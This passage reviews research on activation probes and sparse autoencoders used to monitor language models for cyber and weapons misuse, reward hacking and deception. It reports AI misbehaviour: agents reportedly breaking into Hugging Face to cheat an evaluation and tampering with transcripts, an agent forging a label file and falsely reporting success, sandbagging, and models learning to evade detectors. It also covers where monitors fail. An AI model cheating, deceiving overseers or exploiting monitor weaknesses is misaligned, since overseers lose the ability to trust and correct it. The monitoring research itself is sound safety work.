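It is harder to predict how many errors a cascade will make, because the errors of its two stages probably aren't independent. An engineer's question about how an exploit works, for example, could easily mislead both the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash wrongly flags about 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, and the probe wrongly flags 0.7%. If these errors were independent, the cascade would raise about 20 false alarms per million requests. In the worst case, the probe also flags every harmless prompt that Flash flags, and about 3,000 false alarms per million remain. By the same reasoning, the cascade would catch between 83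 and 91 of the 100 harmful requests. Developers have to test the two stages together to find out where in these ranges a real system falls.

Kramár and colleagues tested a slightly different cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as harmful, and Flash classifies the rest. In the main results, the lowest error came from sending about 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives the share as about 3%. This cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. A cascade can be more accurate than Flash because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. But the error bars overlap again, and the team chose the best operating point using the test data, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

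### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic reached a similar design. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a less compute-intensive way to detect requests about biological weapons. They trained several monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared them with separate language models trained on the same data. This comparison is tougher than Google's because the competing models were trained for the task, not just prompted.

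Their mean linear probe did worse than the smallest of these models. They then tried keeping the same probe but replacing the average with a running score that gives recent tokens more weight:

score(t) = 0.5 × s(t) + 0.5 × score(t − 1)

Here s(t) is the probe's output for the current token, and the monitor uses the highest value of the running score. With this change, the probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% to 9% as much compute as the main model, while the probe itself added almost none. Using the probe as the first stage of a cascade reduced the compute needed for monitoring more than tenfold, with little loss of accuracy.

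Kramár and colleagues used the same running score to detect cyberattacks, with much worse results. It caught 98% of long attacks, but it also flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-message conversations about security. This may be partly because their linear probes were weakly tuned. Biological weapons may also be easier to distinguish from ordinary conversation than cyberattacks are from normal programming.

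*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes its answer. This complicates training because the label applies to a whole exchange, and even a harmful exchange usually starts with harmless text. If training pushed every token's score towards the final label, it would raise the probe's scores on ordinary openings.

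Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and then weighting the loss at each position t in proportion to exp(z(t)), where z(t) is the averaged score. Positions that look harmless get very little weight, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score without being penalised for what comes later. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one false alarm in live use cuts off the rest of the answer.

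When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and averages the two scores with almost equal weight. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic doesn't know how many of the requests it would have refused were harmful, so 0.05% isn't a false positive rate.

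The researchers compared four versions of the system:

| System | Computing cost relative to the oldest | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the first stage | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe's main benefit was reducing computation. Adding it cut the computation needed by a further factor of eight, while refusals rose slightly. The earlier cascade, which had no probe, already refused less traffic than the final system does, so the fall in refusals from the original 0.38% came from other improvements. The researchers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

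The probe did improve accuracy when combined with a language-model classifier. This pair worked better than two language-model classifiers combined, even though all of them had learned from the same data. On attack prompts, the probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This suggests that the activations contain information that another model reading the text tends to miss. It is also direct evidence that the errors of the two stages overlap only partly.

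None of these monitors is completely secure against determined attackers, and a low error rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't show how well a monitor will resist them.

### Probes for longer tasks

By late 2026, much of the work that worried security teams took place in long sessions where a model ran commands and edited files. A monitor for these sessions has to find the harmful step among many harmless ones. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for this purpose at Reflection AI, on the company's Beam model. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, compared with about 500 billion in Beam. It updates a running memory at each token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the session.

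The researchers split each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and had a language model label over a million of them. They set each monitor's threshold so it flagged at most about 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%.

The probe's lead is less impressive because it also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The two are nearly equal at detecting whether a session contains anything harmful, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. At a stricter setting that flags about 1% of harmless sessions, the probe keeps a clear lead, catching 80% of harmful sessions compared with 65% for Kimi K3.

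Kimi K3 also had only a prompt describing the policy, while the probe had learned from a million examples labelled under that policy. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of reading activations from the benefit of specialised training. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a better test. On isolated requests, all three language models that Alfano and colleagues tried did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

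Accuracy kept improving with more labelled chunks, up to a million, with no clear sign of levelling off. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. A developer that releases a new model every few months has to collect new activations and retrain the probe each time, although it can reuse the labelled text.

### Running a probe inside the serving software

Running a probe takes very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

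The practical difficulty is greater, because the probe needs activations from software designed to generate text as quickly as possible. The main problem, according to *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), is that serving software processes many users' requests together, and the mix changes at every step as requests arrive and finish. One step may contain part of one user's long prompt and single new tokens for 20 other users. The monitor has to match activations to requests again at each step, or it may block the wrong user.

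Undercurrent, an open-source library, does this for vLLM, a widely used serving program. It also handles subtler problems. In some models, for example, vLLM delays adding a layer's output to the residual stream, so a tool that saves the obvious variable gets only part of the activation. A probe trained on complete activations would then produce meaningless scores with no error message.

An operator can run a probe in two ways. An inline probe makes generation wait for its verdict. The delay it adds at each step is approximately:

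delay = Σ m × (time to copy an activation + time to run the probe)

Here m is the number of activations a probe reads in that step, and the sum covers all inline probes. If copying takes 0.1 milliseconds and running the probe takes 0.2, a probe that reads one activation per token adds 0.3 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. An asynchronous probe runs separately and adds no such delay, but the model may write more text before the probe raises an alarm.

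Even an inline probe can't always stop the next token. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token usually appears. If a probe takes too long, the operator has to choose between letting the request continue, which risks missing an attack, and ending it, which means refusing a request only because the computer was slow. In vLLM, waiting for one user's probe also delays everyone else in the same batch.

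Alfano and colleagues measured the probe's effect on speed with 64 users at once. When the probe shared the four graphics processors running Beam, the system produced 4.8% less text per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate fifth processor reduced the loss in text output to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware. Both options are probably still much cheaper than having a large language model read every step.

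### Does this count as a success for mechanistic interpretability?

These probes meet most of the practical criteria that interpretability research often fails to meet. They inform a specific decision, researchers have compared them with strong alternatives on unfamiliar data, and companies have measured their side effects and costs. At least two leading developers have built them into systems for live models. OpenAI also uses them as the first layer of a system that monitors its own models for misconduct, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

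None of this required anyone to explain how a model recognises a cyberattack. Under Nanda and colleagues' definitions, the probes are clearly mechanistic because they use the model's internals, but it is doubtful that they count as interpretability, because an accurate probe doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

A result from Anthropic adds to this doubt. Cunningham and colleagues also tried retraining just the last layer of the main model as a classifier, sharing all the earlier layers. This took more compute than a probe but was more accurate, and it did about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter as much compute as the main model. Few people would call retraining a layer interpretability. Probes and retrained layers both work because they reuse what a large model has already computed, and engineers were reusing trained networks in this way long before they used probes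 to monitor chatbots.

Interpretability researchers can reply that they developed probes, studied which layers to read, and showed that simple directions often track concepts. Without that work, companies might not have thought to try a classifier this small. This is a good argument that the field has been useful, but much weaker evidence that explaining a model's mechanisms is useful, as the more ambitious researchers have promised.

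Understanding how a probe works could still help researchers improve it. The selected Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary prompts, so it may be responding partly to the topic. The researchers found its weaknesses by testing it on more kinds of prompt. Knowing which computations the probe relies on might let them predict such failures before users run into them, but no one tried this in these studies.

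Shone and Dunlap come closer to using an explanation. They chose individual neurons based on what makes each one fire and what it adds to the model's output, and used them to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. A trained probe is the better choice for a company that already has thousands of labelled attacks, but the neurons could be more useful before anyone has collected examples of a new kind of misuse.

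## Detecting cheating and deception

Security experts labelled the training data for Google's cyberattack probe by reading each request. Cheating and deception are harder to label because the text alone often isn't enough to identify them. If a coding model reports that all tests pass, the report may be true, it may be an honest mistake, or the model may have altered the tests and be hiding it. To tell these apart, a labeller has to know what the model did. To identify deception, they also have to know what it believed and was trying to achieve.

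Reward hacking is cheating in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task's author wanted. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes the incident and reports that models involved in it also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

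### Averaging and subtracting

The simplest detector finds a direction, w, by averaging and subtracting activations, as researchers do for personality traits, but with honest and deceptive examples. This is called the difference-of-means method. The score of a new text is the projection of its activation, h, onto w:

w = (average of deceptive activations) − (average of honest activations)

score = w·h

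Suppose activations had only two entries, with an honest average of (2, 1) and a deceptive average of (4, 0). Then w is (2, −1). The honest average scores 3 and the deceptive average scores 8, so a reasonable threshold is the midpoint, 5.5. A new text with the activation (3.5, 0.5) scores 6.5, so the detector flags it.

Unlike a trained probe, this method ignores how widely the examples scatter around each average. Like the trait directions, w can also reflect something other than its label. If the deceptive examples are more like fiction than the honest ones, w will point partly towards fiction.

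Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing passages from the same run of a model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) averages the differences between such passages across runs, so the topic of the task should have little effect on the direction.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. These models are large, and Kimi says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

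These rates are high partly because the definition is broad. Goodfire's examples include models recognising that they are in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory after being told to work it out. Most people would consider these less serious than stealing an answer key. The high rates also make accuracy a poor measure of a detector, because a detector that flagged every run would be right 50% to 96% of the time.

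Goodfire found its direction by applying the difference-of-means method to simple synthetic examples of code. To check that the direction represented a real concept and not a quirk of those examples, the team looked for the web text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another described a system for turning aerial photographs into maps that cheated by hiding information in the image. Neither passage resembles the synthetic code, so the direction probably tracks something like gaming a measure.

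This is weaker evidence that models internally represent their own cheating, because the writers of those passages were discussing cheating rather than doing it. A direction that responds to the topic might also respond when a model considers a shortcut and rejects it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* uses a harder test, in which the direction has to separate passages where a model hacks from passages where it declines to.

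Goodfire reports that its probes work well outside the data used to train them, and that they catch hacks missed by a language model reading the written reasoning. If so, they would be valuable, because reading everything that agents write is expensive. Goodfire mentions that one Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. But Goodfire sells such monitors, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

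Other studies give mixed evidence on how much activations add. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a very small model learned to exploit a flaw the researcher had planted in an arithmetic checker. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as searching for particular strings. The model only learned obvious hacks, so the experiment doesn't show how the two methods compare on subtle ones.

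*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* offers nine tasks on which GPT 5.2, reading a model's reasoning, does poorly on unfamiliar data. Probes often did better than language models given only a prompt or a few examples, but so did a method based on word frequencies. A probe's advantage over a language model that reads the reasoning therefore may not come from the activations. As with the cyberattack probes, a fairer comparison is with a text classifier trained on the same labels.

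*HackTrace* (2026) found that a model's activations while it writes code add information beyond what the finished program provides. Combining the two gave the most accurate detector that didn't need another language model to read the work. The study also found that labels must record whether a model attempted a shortcut, not whether the shortcut succeeded. Researchers have to keep training problems out of the test set, since a probe may otherwise detect problems that invite cheating rather than the cheating itself.

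*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If cheating is getting rarer, a larger share of a probe's alarms would be false, as happens with rare harmful requests.

OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with activation probes. But training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*).

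### Probes for deception

Much of the recent work on detecting deception builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The researchers instruct a model to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or use the same instruction with "deceptive" instead of "honest". In both cases, they insert the same factual statement as the model's answer, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the". The probe is a linear classifier that learns to tell from the model's activations which instruction it received.

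Since the answers are identical, the classifier can't rely on their wording. It also ignores the last five tokens of each answer, so it has to classify each answer before the statement turns out to be true or false. These constraints are meant to make it learn to recognise an intention to deceive.

The probe worked well on situations unlike its training data, including a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on a safety test. Its AUROC was above 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. But the probe sometimes flagged honest answers as deceptive, had learned spurious correlations, and made errors when it combined the scores of many tokens into one. Other researchers later found that probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play.

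A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at a strict threshold. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained a probe to detect false claims in agents' reports and got an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. The agents took 16 turns on average, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm is probably higher than these percentages. The detection rates are also imprecise because they are based on only 37 deceptive runs.

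Natarajan and colleagues applied the 2025 recipe to Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. They also tried other pairs of instructions, each written for a specific kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table shows the AUROC for the original pair and for whichever specific pair did best.

| What the model did | Original wording | Best specific wording |
|---|---|---|
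| Tried to convince a user of something false about itself | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Produced disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Stood by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperformed | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicted facts it knew, under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues picked the best wording of the instructions after seeing the results, so the last column is an upper limit. When they picked one wording in advance for all the datasets, the average was 0.721. Across 2,000 probes, the wording explained about 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training facts. They recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

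Detectors did even worse in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), which tested several of them on four kinds of lie by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The difference-of-means direction had an average AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing, and an ordinary linear probe scored 0.47. On false denials of knowing how to do something hazardous, the difference-of-means direction rated the truthful answer as more deceptive than the lie in more than 80% of pairs. A developer could fix this by reversing the direction, but only after seeing labelled lies of that kind.

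The activations did contain the information needed to detect deception. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it averaged 0.93. Natarajan and colleagues also trained and tested probes on the same dataset, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Probes can therefore detect a kind of lie they were trained on, but there is little sign so far of a single direction for deception in general.

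### The problem of ground truth

Better probes may not be enough. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody can currently validate a detector for strategic deception, which they consider the most important kind. A system deceives strategically when it systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic or not, and Smith and colleagues think the existing examples aren't clear enough.

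Some apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened without planning to change what a predator believes, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. That model is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that flags it might miss a model that plans to deceive, and a good detector of planned deception might correctly not flag the Alice model.

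Other examples may be role-play. In a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Like an actor saying false things on stage, a model that treats a prompt as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone.

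A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, Gemini was being honest when it falsely said it was Qwen.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. Another is to label an example as deceptive when the model's written reasoning reveals a plan to deceive. This works for current models, but a detector tested only on such examples might detect only the written plan and miss a model that deceives without writing one. A third is to train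 a model to hold a known false belief, but researchers still have to check that the training worked.

A detector built on simple cases might still work on harder ones. Smith and colleagues accept this, but argue that nobody could demonstrate it, and that a developer would need such a demonstration before delaying a release because of a probe's score. They also acknowledge that the problem affects methods that only read a model's output.

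They are more hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. In one *AgentDecept* task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the file was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original name, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. A language model identified such cases by comparing each agent's report with a record of what the agent had seen and done. Among the runs where it reached a verdict, it classified 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports as deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's.

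These labels don't depend on intent, so they are easier to check. But a probe that does well on them may be detecting careless reports as much as planned deception. The probe in this study also couldn't have read the original agent's intentions, because it used the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processing the agent's transcripts.

A model's intent hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a parcel label was sent. It matters much more in the scenario described by *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, where a model deceives its evaluators and does serious harm after release. The objection from Smith and colleagues is therefore strong against claims to detect scheming, but weaker against probes for reward hacking, because researchers can often check what the model did.

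### Ruling out deception

Even a validated detector might not justify confidence that a model is honest. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) expects that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" means roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Many people have hoped that interpretability would show whether a model is honest, because a deceptive model's internal computations should be harder to fake than its outputs. Nanda used to find this argument persuasive but now rejects it.

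Advocates of interpretability are right about the weaknesses of behavioural tests, but Nanda thinks they overlook equally serious weaknesses in interpretability. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of a network's computations to check their explanations against. Showing that a model is not deceptive is especially hard, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, which takes only one convincing finding.

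One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, and so wouldn't have to prove that the rest contained no deceptive machinery. Another reader replied that existing explanations are nowhere near that complete, even for small components. Nanda agreed that the idea could help if feasible, but warned that parts that make sense individually might still combine in unexpected ways.

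Another reply is that current comparisons may underrate interpretability. Companies train their chatbots heavily to sound friendly and honest, while researchers put much less effort into shaping what their experimental models say. Asking a model about its goals might therefore work better on experimental models than on commercial ones, whose activations could reveal more than their answers. This is plausible, but it only supports using activations as additional evidence, which Nanda also favours.

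A probe can be useful as a second check even if it isn't reliable by itself. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's output misses 20% of deceptive acts. If a probe catches half of those, the two together miss 10%. If the probe catches only acts that the monitor already catches, they still miss 20%. The probe's value therefore depends on whether it catches deception that the monitor misses, which developers can measure on known cases even if they can't prove that a model is honest.

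## Discovering concepts nobody has labelled

The probes described so far learned from labelled examples of cyberattacks, reward hacking or lies. A developer who knows only that a model has started behaving oddly has nothing to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a large dictionary of directions from ordinary activations without labels, and researchers then search the dictionary for anything relevant.

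### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers z, usually much longer than x, with one entry per latent. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its latent is. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give a common version of the loss:

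loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the activity of all the latents, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, an SAE could reconstruct every activation by combining many latents that mean nothing individually.

Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly by setting the first two latents to 3 and 4, or by setting only the third to 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single latent.

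The penalty also biases the SAE slightly towards understating how active a latent is. Setting the third latent to 4.95 instead of 5 raises the error by 0.0025 but lowers the penalty by 0.005. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents for each input. A survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), describes several other ways to limit the number of active latents and finds that reconstruction quality alone isn't enough to rank them.

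### Naming the latents

Training produces latents with numbers but no names, and there are too many to inspect by hand. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a typical solution in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They show a language model ten phrases that activate a latent and ten that don't, and ask what the first ten have in common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains one way to check a label. Researchers give a language model only the label and some new text, have it predict where the latent will be active, and correlate its predictions with the real activations.

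Automatic labels for latents are sometimes wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Average label scores can also mislead. In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team imagine an SAE in which most latents each detect one specific pair of words, while a few uninterpretable latents do nearly all the reconstruction. The average label score would be excellent, but most of the latents active on any given sentence would be uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

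### What the dictionary leaves out

The SAE reconstructs an activation x as x̂ and leaves the difference, e = x − x̂, unexplained. To find out whether e contains anything important, the DeepMind team trained one probe for harmful requests on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. The second probe's AUROC was lower than the first's by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

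A smaller reconstruction error may not make probes more accurate, though. The design in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) rebuilt activations more accurately than the SAE it started from, but probes on the two were almost equally accurate, at 93.71% and 93.69%.

The error also complicates experiments. A researcher who changes one latent and then substitutes the decoder's output for the activation has deleted e as well, and either change could have caused the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error, where z′ is the changed list of latents:

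x′ = x + W_dec (z′ − z)

Latents can also miss a concept even when the reconstruction is good. The concept may be split across several latents, or a specialised latent may sometimes replace a general one. A latent for dogs might be inactive on text about poodles because another latent covers poodles, so an inactive latent is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

### Tests on known concepts

Researchers had reason to hope that SAEs would improve probes. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, so it should work better on new data.

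The DeepMind team tested this on harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data included four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal, and the test for distribution shift used two others. The team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The training set had about 4,000 examples, and the distribution-shift test set had a similar number.

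A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 under distribution shift. The best single latent from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse than the linear probe under shift, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

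The team couldn't tell why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have missed some of the relevant directions, or its latents may represent accidental patterns as readily as real ones. The team lowered the priority of SAE research, citing its own failure and similar ones elsewhere.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and the names of basketball players. For each dataset, they selected the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them, usually with 16 or 128 latents. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied to the original activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after compressing the data, nearest neighbours, boosted decision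 trees and a small neural network.

They tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had the five standard methods. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Under normal conditions, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score.

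They then tried conditions in which meaningful latents ought to help more:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
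| Distribution shift | Eight datasets, with changes such as translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

A latent for "living room" identified the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. This failure under distribution shift was easy to trace, since the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English but didn't indicate that the latent would fail in French.

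The results also depended on the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers let the SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, the probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, but the standard methods still used only the last token. After the researchers added an attention probe to the standard methods, which can also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

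### What SAEs have found

SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know which concept to look for. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to study why language models make things up. They found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film as something it can recall facts about.

Intervening on these directions changed whether a chat model refused to answer. The SAEs were trained on activations from the base model, before its chat training, so the chat training probably reused an existing mechanism for recognising names. The directions also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about the person or film to the end of the prompt. This doesn't fully explain hallucination, since a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong.

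Peng and colleagues give another example, from Anthropic's work with a close relative of the SAE. A model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". A component for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Further interventions supported this. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after guessing which word to look for.

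SAEs can also help people study text rather than models, for example to learn what makes readers click on a headline. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts. They use a regression to select the latents that best predict clicks, and a language model to name them. Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

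The naming step can ruin a good prediction, and the researchers derive a limit on the damage. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature, where outcomes run from 0 to 1. Then:

|S(name) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(concept absent), P(latent inactive))

Precision and recall measure how well the named concept matches the latent's activity. Suppose headlines that activate a latent win 70% of comparisons and other headlines win 40%, so S(latent) is 0.30. If precision and recall are both 0.9, and the latent and the concept are each absent from 95% of headlines, the right-hand side is about 0.105. The win rates of headlines with and without the named concept must then differ by at least 0.19. If precision and recall are both 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.32, which exceeds S(latent), so the bound no longer guarantees any difference.

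Movva and colleagues generated 60 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. On data they had set aside, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 from each of three other methods. Their method was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. In the headline data, the website had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article, so differences in clicks reflect the wording. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so mentioning surprise may not have caused the difference in clicks.

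Jiang and colleagues used SAEs to compare the responses of different chatbots. They passed the responses through a single open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counted how often each latent in its SAE was active. A language model then turned the largest differences into hypotheses, and another checked them against the responses. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. Generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

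In a harder test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They looked for pairs of latents that occurred together unusually often even though their labels had little in common. This recovered the hidden combinations, whereas a language model that read the texts found them only when the texts were in certain orders. The method also found a real quirk in Tulu 3, an open model, which had learned from its training data to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to maths prompts in a particular format.

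### Does the division of labour hold up?

Peng and colleagues propose that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. A developer would find a concept with an SAE, label examples of it, and then train an ordinary probe on those examples.

An SAE's latents contain no more information than the activation they came from, and usually less, so a probe trained on the activation starts with an advantage. But a probe can't produce a list of candidate concepts, as an SAE can. Errors also do less harm in discovery, because researchers can check a proposed concept directly against the data and then stop using the latent. A latent that misses half the headlines that mention surprise is a poor detector of surprise, but it may still suggest the right hypothesis.

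The SAE results on text don't show that SAEs find concepts that are "unknown" in the sense of being new to people. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, and the discovery is that it predicts clicks.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the negative half of the proposal. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight text-classification datasets and two small models, and SAE latents never beat the original activations. A slower method that computes the sparse list separately for each input did slightly better than the activations, though the paper includes a correction to this part of the results. Sparse representations may therefore have more potential for known concepts than today's SAEs show.

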